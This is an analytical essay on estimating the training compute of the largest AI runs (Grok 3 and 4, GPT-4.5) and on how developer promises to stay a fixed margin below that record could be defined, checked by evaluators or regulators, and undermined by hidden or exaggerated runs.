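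Some developers state their compute. Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 when it announced the model. More often, developers give information that outsiders can use to derive a figure. Inflection later said that its next model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead because it assumed that the new model, which was better than Inflection-2, had used at least as much compute.

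Statements about cost leave the size of a run even more uncertain. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Reasonable assumptions can differ enough to produce a range this wide. At $4 an hour, $40 million buys 10 million hours on an H100, which yield 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation. At $2 an hour, $80 million buys 40 million hours, which yield 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP if utilisation is 50% and the developer stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, roughly doubling the chip's speed.

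When even such hints are missing, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out known models in turn and predicted their compute from the others. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the worst predictions was for DeepSeek-V2, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

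The method assumes that every developer gets about the same performance from each operation, so it overestimates the size of efficient developers' runs and underestimates the size of inefficient developers' runs. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for models that reason at length before answering, because their scores probably relate differently to training compute.

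### What the confidence labels mean

Each record in Epoch AI's database has a confidence label. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The label covers compute, parameters and data size, and reflects whichever is least certain.

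Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses a different set of labels (High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative) and does not give an uncertainty range for each. These labels do not fully match those in the documentation, which uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports. The list labels GPT-4 Low-precision and Grok 3 High-precision.

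If High-precision means the same as Confident, there is a 90% chance that Grok 3's compute lies between 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer keeping a margin of 5 below the central estimate could train at up to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the record could actually be anywhere from 1.7 to 15 times as large as its run. With a margin of 2, the developer could train at up to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and might unknowingly have the largest run in the world.

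Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from M. A developer has its own logs, and the European Commission expects companies to estimate their training compute to within 30%, even before a run has finished.

### What xAI said about Grok 3

xAI and Musk described Grok 3's compute in three different ways over about seven weeks. In early January 2025, Musk wrote on X that pretraining was complete, "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". Shilov quoted the post in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* and inferred from the timing that the run had used xAI's Colossus supercomputer, which then had about 100,000 H100 chips. Musk did not mention the number of chips in his post.

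At the launch livestream on 17 February, xAI's researchers said that Grok 3 had taken 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). The trade magazine R&D World reported the same two numbers as a comparison between xAI's new supercomputer and its old one, and said Musk thought the real value could be closer to 15. Two days after the launch, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) claimed ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models" but did not name those models.

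The multiple of 15 may well refer to the number of chips. Musk also said that Grok 2 had used fewer than 8,000 chips, which fits, since 100,000 is 15 times about 6,700. The multiples of 15 and 10 would then be compatible, because 15 times as many chips running for two-thirds as long do ten times as much computation.

The table shows the run size each clue implies and the corresponding cap at k = 5. The rows based on hardware assume 40% utilisation and the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

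| Basis for the estimate | Grok 3 (FLOP) | Cap at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × Grok 2, at 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| 15 × Grok 2 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 10 × GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 200 million chip-hours | 2.8 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2 × 10^25 |

These are not six independent measurements. The Grok 2 figure is itself an Epoch AI estimate, based on the same kinds of evidence as the Grok 3 figure. GPT-4o is only one candidate for the "previous state-of-the-art". R&D World cites Wikipedia for the 200 million chip-hours, which would be 83 days on 100,000 chips.

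Epoch AI says it based its estimate for Grok 3 on the training time, the available hardware and public statements from xAI and Musk. The estimate is 4.6 × 10^26 operations, close to 15 times Grok 2, which is near the limit of what the hardware could have done. Colossus started up in September 2024 and Musk announced the end of pretraining in early January, about four months later. If all 100,000 chips had worked on Grok 3 for 120 days at 40% utilisation, they would have performed 4.1 × 10^26 operations. Reaching Epoch's figure would have taken about 45% utilisation with no interruptions, the use of 8-bit numbers for part of the run, or further training after January. A figure near 3 × 10^26 requires none of these, so it seems at least as likely, and the High-precision label seems to overstate how precise the estimate is.

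xAI could settle the matter with one number. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, it had not disclosed the model's architecture, parameter counts, training data or training methods at launch, nor the amount of processing. The same article puts the cluster at 200,000 H100s, which can hardly be right for pretraining. The second 100,000 chips were not ready until December at the earliest, and xAI wrote in February that it was still preparing to train larger models on the full 200,000. Even given the three trillion parameters that Musk's later remarks imply, nobody outside the company can apply the 6 × P × D formula without knowing the number of tokens, and how many of the parameters are in use at a time if the model is a mixture of experts.

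A developer that promised a margin of 5 and started a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2025 would have kept its promise if Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but broken it if Grok 3 took 3.0 × 10^26. There would be respectable evidence for either figure, and the developer would have had good reason to prefer the higher one when it planned the run.

### Grok 4 and the second stage of training

Grok 4 has been the largest known run since July 2025. Its compute is harder to estimate because much more of its training was reinforcement learning. A slide at its launch suggested that pretraining and reinforcement learning had each used as much compute as Grok 3's pretraining.

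The slide may have measured chip time instead of operations. In reinforcement learning, a model writes out long attempts at a problem one token at a time, and chips might perform only a third to a fifth as many operations per hour doing this as they do in pretraining. If pretraining took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning took the same number of operations, the total is 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the two stages took the same chip time, the total is 3.6 to 4 × 10^26. At k = 5, the cap is 1.2 × 10^26 in the first case and as little as 7.2 × 10^25 in the second.

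Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 operations lies between these totals but fits neither reading well. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's chip time at 246 million hours, based on what it knew of Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. That is about a quarter more than the 200 million hours reported for Grok 3. If the two stages had used equal chip time, the total would have been roughly twice Grok 3's. Performing 5 × 10^26 operations in 246 million hours would also require 57% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, which is above the range Epoch AI considers typical. At 40% utilisation, the same hours give 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Some 8-bit training would explain the gap. Epoch AI warns that its estimate is uncertain because xAI's statements are "often vague".

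Grok 4 may not have been a separate run. xAI charged the same prices for it as for Grok 3, which would make sense if both were built on the same pretrained model. Epoch AI counts such models as one run, as with DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. By that rule, the largest known run might have begun in 2024 and produced two flagship models. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it wrote that the model was still in training and would get frequent updates over the following months. Its total training compute must have kept rising after the launch, but no published figure shows by how much.

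### What belongs to a run

A developer measures its own run, while outsiders estimate the reference run, so the two figures can easily cover different things. Suppose the leader spends 4 × 10^26 FLOP on pretraining and 2 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, but outsiders record only the pretraining. With a margin of 5, a developer that counts both stages of its own run may use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 7.5 times less than the leader used. If instead outsiders count both of the leader's stages and the developer counts only its own pretraining, the developer may pretrain with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it divides its compute between the stages as the leader does, it uses 1.8 × 10^26 in total, only 3.3 times less than the leader.

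Two legal texts offer ready-made rules. The European Commission's guidelines contain a fairly detailed list, because under the AI Act a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks, has a shorter definition that applies above 10^26 operations. AGORA's archive of AI laws includes its text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The table compares both texts with Epoch AI's practice.

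| Does it count? | European Commission | SB 53 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning in a separate column |
| Continued training of an existing model | Yes, added to the original run | Yes, added to the original run | Base model included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
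| Training the larger model in distillation | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed or exploratory runs | No | Not mentioned | No, final run only |
| 8-bit operations | Same as 16-bit | No adjustment | No adjustment |

All three would count continued pretraining toward the total. Otherwise, a developer could evade the margin by starting small and repeatedly extending the same model. The European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run, before and after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. It also counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer starts from, so a company that trained a rival's published model a little further could not claim to have made a small run.

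Reinforcement learning is less straightforward than it appears in the table, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting parameters. The European Commission has two definitions of training compute. For models that pose no systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which arguably leaves out the attempts. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A promise that referred only to "training compute as defined by the European Commission" would not specify which definition applied. Even the broader definition excludes auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts.

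Epoch AI's separate column for fine-tuning creates a similar problem. Whether reinforcement learning belongs there depends partly on how the developer describes it, so Epoch's main figure may include it for one model and omit it for another. This used to make little difference, because most language models got about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in everything afterward, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers learned to use far more compute after pretraining, and the figures for Grok 4 show how much a model's total can now depend on whether reinforcement learning is counted.

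Synthetic data is text that a model writes for another model, or a later version of itself, to learn from. The European Commission counts all the compute used to generate it, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. One objection is that a company may generate a great deal of text for many purposes and cannot easily say which part of it led to which model. Outsiders also cannot see this compute, which is a more serious problem for a margin. The 6 × P × D formula covers only the tokens a model trained on, and an estimate from chips covers only the period of the run. A developer that followed the Commission's rule for its own runs would therefore count compute that is almost certainly missing from M, making its promise stricter than the stated k. The Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, so a developer could reduce its count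 by publishing the data.

The rules conflict most over distillation. The European Commission leaves out the compute that trained the larger model, whereas the example rules in Keep the Future Human include it. Epoch AI calls the related case of synthetic data from a larger model an open question. The choice matters less for a margin than for a legal threshold, provided the promise covers every run and not only released models. The cap then applies to the larger model too, so a developer could not train it at five times the cap, keep it private and release only a small model distilled from it. Gaps remain when both models are just under the cap, or when the larger model belongs to another company. Adding the larger model's compute would close the first gap, but in the second case it would put almost any model distilled from a record-sized one over the cap, however little compute the developer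 itself had used.

The European Commission's treatment of failed runs is hard to reconcile with its treatment of synthetic data. It excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, but it counts 90 discarded synthetic samples if they helped to find the best 10. A company that trained and discarded full-size models could argue that they were only experiments, although the reasoning for synthetic data implies that they should count. The compute outside final runs is large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, whereas GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $1.2 billion even with the highest chip count, duration and price that Epoch AI considered. Outsiders estimate the record from final runs, so a developer that included its experiments would again be counting more than M includes.

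The number format affects the estimate more than it affects the rule. A given model and data set need about the same number of operations in 8 bits as in 16, so the 6 × P × D formula gives the same answer for both. But an outsider who knows only the chips and the duration has to guess the format, and a wrong guess changes the result by a factor of about two. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, 90 days on Colossus would have produced 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting all operations equally, as the European Commission does, is still the only practical choice, because discounting 8-bit work would require knowing the number format of the rival's run, which the rival rarely publishes.

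SB 53 comes closest to acknowledging that outsiders often cannot verify whether a model is covered. It requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can do so when it reviews the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Published accounts of the same record can differ widely. Every estimate of Grok 3 in the table above is at least 2.8 times the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the think tank Brookings, in an explanation of the law, wrote that no current model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which is almost certainly wrong.

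### GPT-4.5 and estimates that change

Estimates can also change after a developer has relied on them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted two public models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, citing Epoch AI. One was Grok 3, and the other was presumably GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. A later version of Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate Low precision.

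The later figure is probably the less accurate one. Epoch AI derived it from benchmark scores, but when it estimated what OpenAI had spent on the model, it worked from the hardware, explaining that it had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. Its low estimate assumed 40,000 chips running for 90 days, and its high estimate assumed 100,000 chips running for 165 days. At 40% utilisation, these give 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, since each combines two unlikely values, but even the lower one is almost twice the figure on the list.

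In a September 2025 article, Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less, but elsewhere it uses a pretraining cost of around $200 million to illustrate its argument. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $500 million would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP and $200 million about 1.4 × 10^26. The benchmark method's figure may be so much lower because of the method's bias, since an estimate based on GPT-4.5's scores would understate the run's size if the model got unusually little performance out of its compute.

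It is somewhat uncertain which run is the largest. The high estimate for GPT-4.5 exceeds Epoch AI's figures for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, and a fairly ordinary estimate of 3.6 × 10^26 exceeds the low estimates for both. Grok 4 is still the best candidate, but a promise that refers to "the largest run" without specifying a source could mean a different company's model depending on which estimate is used.

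M is also biased upward because the record is the highest of several uncertain estimates, and the highest is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. Suppose five companies each trained a model with the same compute, and outsiders estimated the compute of each model from benchmarks, with independent errors averaging a factor of 2.2. The highest estimate would typically be about three times the true figure, so a developer limited to a third of that estimate could train a model as large as everyone else's. The bias is probably much smaller in practice, because estimates from hardware should have smaller errors and real runs differ in size. But it always raises the cap, and it grows as more companies train models near the record.

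## Runs that are not disclosed

Epoch AI can only estimate the size of a run it knows about. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, it looked at leading companies' recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. A model that a company keeps for its own staff appears in none of these places. A follower's cap therefore depends partly on how much its rivals disclose.

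### What developers still publish

Outsiders calculate the size of a run either from its parameters and tokens or from its chips and training time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, data set sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Both calculations therefore lack at least one input for those models. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, describes only the figure for Inflection-2 as directly reported. It gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

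Companies used to reveal more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how openly they describe their models and how they build them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, and training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers revised their criteria and scored a different set of companies. The change at a single company, AI21 Labs, is clearer. It gave a figure of 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 and none in 2025, although it was still one of the three highest scorers. That run is too small to affect the record for the largest known run, but a larger developer could just as easily stop disclosing its figures.

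The biggest companies still publish information about compute, but it mostly describes the company as a whole. OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts. Anthropic's IPO filing lists $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026, less than a third of it for serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published their pretraining loss over time, which Kaplan describes as the kind of data laboratories rarely share. None of these figures gives the size of a run. Anthropic's December ceiling of 10^26 FLOP comes closest, but it applies to most of the year's models, not all of them.

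METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. This is a commercial reason, but it is also partly a safety reason, since a company that wants the field to slow down should not help its rivals go faster.

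The argument is stronger for training methods than for the size of a run. A rival can copy a method quickly, but one that learns a run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP still has to get the chips to match it. The number has some commercial value, because together with a model's test scores it indicates how efficient the developer's methods are. Wan and colleagues suggest a more general explanation for secrecy, which is that large companies want to avoid the bottom of a transparency ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top. They do not expect market forces to change this for many of the topics they studied.

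### Four meanings of "the largest run"

A promise that refers only to "the largest run" could mean four different things, depending on whose knowledge counts.

A run counts as disclosed if its developer has stated its size or made it possible to calculate. The largest disclosed run on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This excludes Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25, because Meta was still training it and the figure is preliminary. The largest estimated run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. If a developer promises to stay at or below a tenth of the largest run, the cap is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP using disclosed runs and about 5 × 10^25 using estimated ones. The lower cap is less than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and a developer working at the frontier is unlikely to accept it.

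The largest audited run is the largest known to a regulator or an outside evaluator, who may have to keep its size confidential. METR, for example, has seen data on Anthropic's training compute that the public has not. The largest actual run is the largest that anyone has carried out, including runs for models that are never released. There may be nobody who knows which run that is, because each developer has reliable figures only for its own runs.

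If developers report accurately, neither the largest disclosed run nor the largest audited run can be larger than the largest actual run. An estimate of the largest run's size can be too high or too low.

Companies certainly have unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones, and that progress looks faster once these models are included. But a more powerful model does not necessarily take more compute to train, and there is no public evidence that any internal model took more than Grok 4.

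### How each error affects the cap

Suppose a follower has promised a margin of 10, and the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to published estimates. The cap is then 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the follower trains a model with 4.5 × 10^25. The table shows how far below the largest run the follower would be if this information were inaccurate or incomplete. In the last row, the follower's reported run is not its largest.

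| Error | True M (FLOP) | Cap based on true M | True distance below M | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival hides a larger run | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 33 times | Cap tighter than intended |
| A rival exaggerates its run | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 6.7 times | Cap looser than intended |
| Epoch AI later revises the record down | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7.8 times | Apparent breach after the fact |
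| The follower hides its own largest run | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Unknown | Nobody can check the promise |

If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a hidden run three times the size of the known record leaves the follower about eight months further behind the true frontier than it promised. The exaggerated record leaves the follower almost four months closer than it promised, without anyone noticing.

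A downward revision shows that M was too high, as it is when a developer exaggerates, and makes the follower look as if it broke its promise although it did nothing differently. The estimates for Grok 3 differ by more than enough for this to happen. If the promise fixes M when training starts, a later correction does not turn the run into a breach. The model is still closer to the largest run than intended, and a critic could fairly point that out. An upward revision can make a run that exceeded its cap when it began appear to comply.

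Better information about rivals does not reveal the follower's own runs. A follower could train a second model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and use it only internally, to write code or to generate training data for the smaller models it sells. Outsiders would still see only the smaller models, even if they knew M exactly.

### Who gains from silence or boasting

A leader that wants to hold back a restrained follower gains by not disclosing its largest run. If it hides a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the follower has to stay under 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^26. The leader can also raise the cap whenever it likes by publishing the figure. Withholding the figure attracts no attention, since most companies already do so. But a company with the largest run may want investors and potential recruits to know about it.

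Anyone who wants the follower to train larger models gains from an exaggerated record. This includes the follower itself, though it can do little more than quote the highest available estimate, and it may include the follower's suppliers. For example, SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and is also the parent company of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which trained Grok 4. If Anthropic promised to stay some margin below the record, a higher figure for Grok 4 would allow it larger runs, and it might rent more chips from SpaceX to do them.

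There is no evidence that anyone has acted on these incentives. No large developer has adopted a compute margin, so there has been no cap to manipulate yet. xAI advertised Grok 3 as having taken ten times the compute of earlier leading models, but disclosed very little else. Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 out of 100 for transparency in 2025, the joint lowest score. Ordinary marketing is enough to explain xAI's compute claim. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had an interest in how investors saw that comparison, but the figure may still be right.

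### Total capacity as an upper bound

A large run needs many chips, which are harder to hide than the run itself, and a developer's computing capacity limits the size of any run it can carry out. In September 2026, Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Users explorer, which estimates how much capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. It expresses capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second.

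The last column of the table gives that ceiling for a 90-day run on all of a developer's chips, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, as in the earlier estimates for Grok 3.

| Developer | Capacity at end of 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Ceiling for a 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 4.9 × 10^27 |
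| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1.9 × 10^27 |

The lowest ceiling is almost four times the compute used to train Grok 4, so each of the five had enough chips to beat the record without telling anyone. Training with 8-bit numbers would make the ceilings about twice as high. The ceilings are more useful for ruling out exaggerated claims. If SpaceXAI had claimed a 90-day run of 10^28 FLOP at the start of 2026, outsiders could have dismissed the claim, because the company had well under half the necessary capacity even with 8-bit numbers.

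Real runs should be far below these ceilings. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, which would cut its ceiling to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. By Anthropic's own figures, more than half of its $8.9 billion bill went to research and development. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole bill would buy about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the research share would be over 30 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of its 2026 models stayed within. An outsider who used the research budget to estimate Anthropic's largest run could therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

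The capacity estimates also vary in quality. For OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated 1.74 million chips from the company's own figures for electrical power. A separate calculation from cloud spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on OpenAI's memo to investors, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calls potentially biased. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, well below the three-quarters in the memo. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Two Amazon sites that Anthropic probably uses almost exclusively have the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, so a total of more than a million is plausible once its other rented chips are included.

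The explorer covers only these five developers. Together they have 6.1 million H100 equivalents, out of a world total that Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI also concluded that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.5% of the remaining 11 million. Most of those chips are presumably busy with other work or scattered across many sites, but a government or a Chinese company could assemble 160,000 of them without affecting any of Epoch AI's five estimates.

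The ceilings are also nearly a year old. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. The largest known run has hardly grown since July 2025, while the capacity to carry out a larger one in secret has grown quickly.

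### Shares of a company's compute

A breakdown of how a company uses its chips could lower the ceiling. Anthropic published part of such a breakdown in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

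Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, which two accounts describe differently. In EconoTimes, it is the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. In a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), it is the share of AI-led research that went to safety. According to the summary, outsiders would need two things to verify the shares, which are category definitions published with the results and a chance to rerun Anthropic's classifier on a random sample of the work.

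Even if fully verified, these shares would not show how large the largest run is. They are percentages of an unpublished total for a single week, and would not include a run that started on 21 July. They also do not separate individual runs, so a company that used 30% of its research compute on ten medium-sized models would report the same share as one that used 30% on a single record-breaking model. The size of the largest run, as a percentage of a stated total, would be far more useful for setting a margin.

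Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is reasonable for a company's total compute, because chips take up space and have to be paid for. Only the company's internal records show how it divides that total among its runs, so some proposals rely on auditing its workload logs.

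### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can see those records if the company allows it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They might see data like that offered to METR for its October assessment, which included the training compute in each domain and benchmark scores for internal models, according to a METR summary that Mowshowitz quotes. An evaluator with this access could find a large run whose model the company never released.

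The terms of METR's assessment would suit a compute margin quite well. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. To confirm that a developer had kept its promise, an evaluator would only have to publish one sentence stating that no run had exceeded the cap, without revealing the size of the run.

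However, METR was investigating how much AI accelerates research and did not set out to list every training run. An evaluator checking a margin would have to look for runs on rented chips as well as on the systems the company showed it. Readers would also be relying on very few people. Cotra (2026) works at METR, but notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she had not seen the unredacted report.

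Evaluators inside the follower can establish the size of its runs, but they cannot establish the size of M unless every company capable of a record run, including SpaceXAI, also admits them. A single organisation working inside both the follower and the leader could compare their runs without publishing either figure, if both companies allowed it to use their data this way. A leader that benefits from the follower's restraint has little reason to refuse if the organisation reports only a yes or no, but it also gains nothing by agreeing.

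### Confidential reports to a regulator

A regulator could require every developer in its jurisdiction to report, without depending on invitations. The European Commission may already have figures that the public lacks, because the AI Act requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But the Act mainly concerns models put on the European market, so developers may never notify the Commission of a model they keep for internal research.

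Larsen and Dean recommend that companies first disclose their compute use in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. They want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports. Executives could still lie, and employees could conceal work from them. But a chief executive and board liable for a false figure would have good reason to check it first, and a company that could safely exaggerate in a livestream would take a serious risk by doing so in a financial report.

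The regulator would then have to use M without revealing it. If it published the cap, anyone who knew k could multiply the cap by k to get the size of the leader's run. It could instead tell a developer only whether a planned run was allowed, but a developer could still estimate M by asking about enough hypothetical runs. Each reply can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so five questions would narrow a hundredfold uncertainty about M to about 15%. Allowing only one question per actual run would largely prevent this.

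The regulator would not know about some runs, such as those in other countries or in secret government programmes. If one of them were the largest, the regulator's figure for M would be too low, and the follower would have to train smaller models than its promise was meant to require.

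## Developers that lead with smaller runs

A promise to stay below the largest run restrains a developer only if smaller runs produce weaker models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took considerably less, and some had advanced the frontier, which is evidence that smaller runs need not produce weaker models. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

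### Ahead with a fifth of the compute

Anthropic had not promised any margin, but those models would have satisfied a margin of 5 relative to Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A margin of that size should put a developer about a year behind the record, yet Anthropic described some of these models as being at the frontier at release.

The disclosure gives no figure for any single model and does not cover all of them. Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the exceptions may include the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. He expects the models under the line to include several earlier versions of Opus. He uses a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. If that is right, a margin of 5 would have ruled it out, and only a margin below about 1.7 would have allowed it. The promise might then have held back Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 without affecting the ones that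 led earlier.

The factor of five is also uncertain. Lower estimates put Grok 4 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make the factor only 3.5. But the models that took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP might still satisfy a margin of 5.

Outsiders could not have worked this out before the disclosure. Nesov had guessed that the first Opus 4 model took 3 × 10^26 operations, which is at least three times too high if it is one of the models under the line. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate of the hardware behind it from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. Anyone who had used the old estimate to check whether Anthropic was keeping a margin of 5 would have wrongly accused it of a breach.

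### Better algorithms

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks these have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss.

The effect on a margin is easy to work out. Suppose a developer gets e times as much capability out of each operation as the company with the largest run did. Its promise to stay a factor of k below that run then has the effect of a smaller margin:

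effective margin = k / e

If a developer's efficiency advantage, e, is larger than the margin, k, it can keep its promise and still have the better model. Nesov guesses that the methods Anthropic found in 2026 are worth a roughly threefold increase in compute. A margin of 5 against a run that used the old methods would then be equivalent to a margin of about 1.7. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, the developer would be less than four months behind instead of a year.

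Anthropic's efficiency could come from general research progress or from an advantage of its own. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so every model trained in late 2026 benefited from at least another year of research, whoever trained it. For as long as the largest known run stays the same, any follower's effective margin shrinks as methods improve. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he concedes that he cannot see their figures. If he is right, a compute margin is weakest for one of the few developers that have shown any interest in holding back.

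Anthropic seems to have led for part of the year mainly by improving its methods, which a follower with a fixed cap can still do. This weakens the case that the plateau in the largest run puts such a follower at a growing disadvantage.

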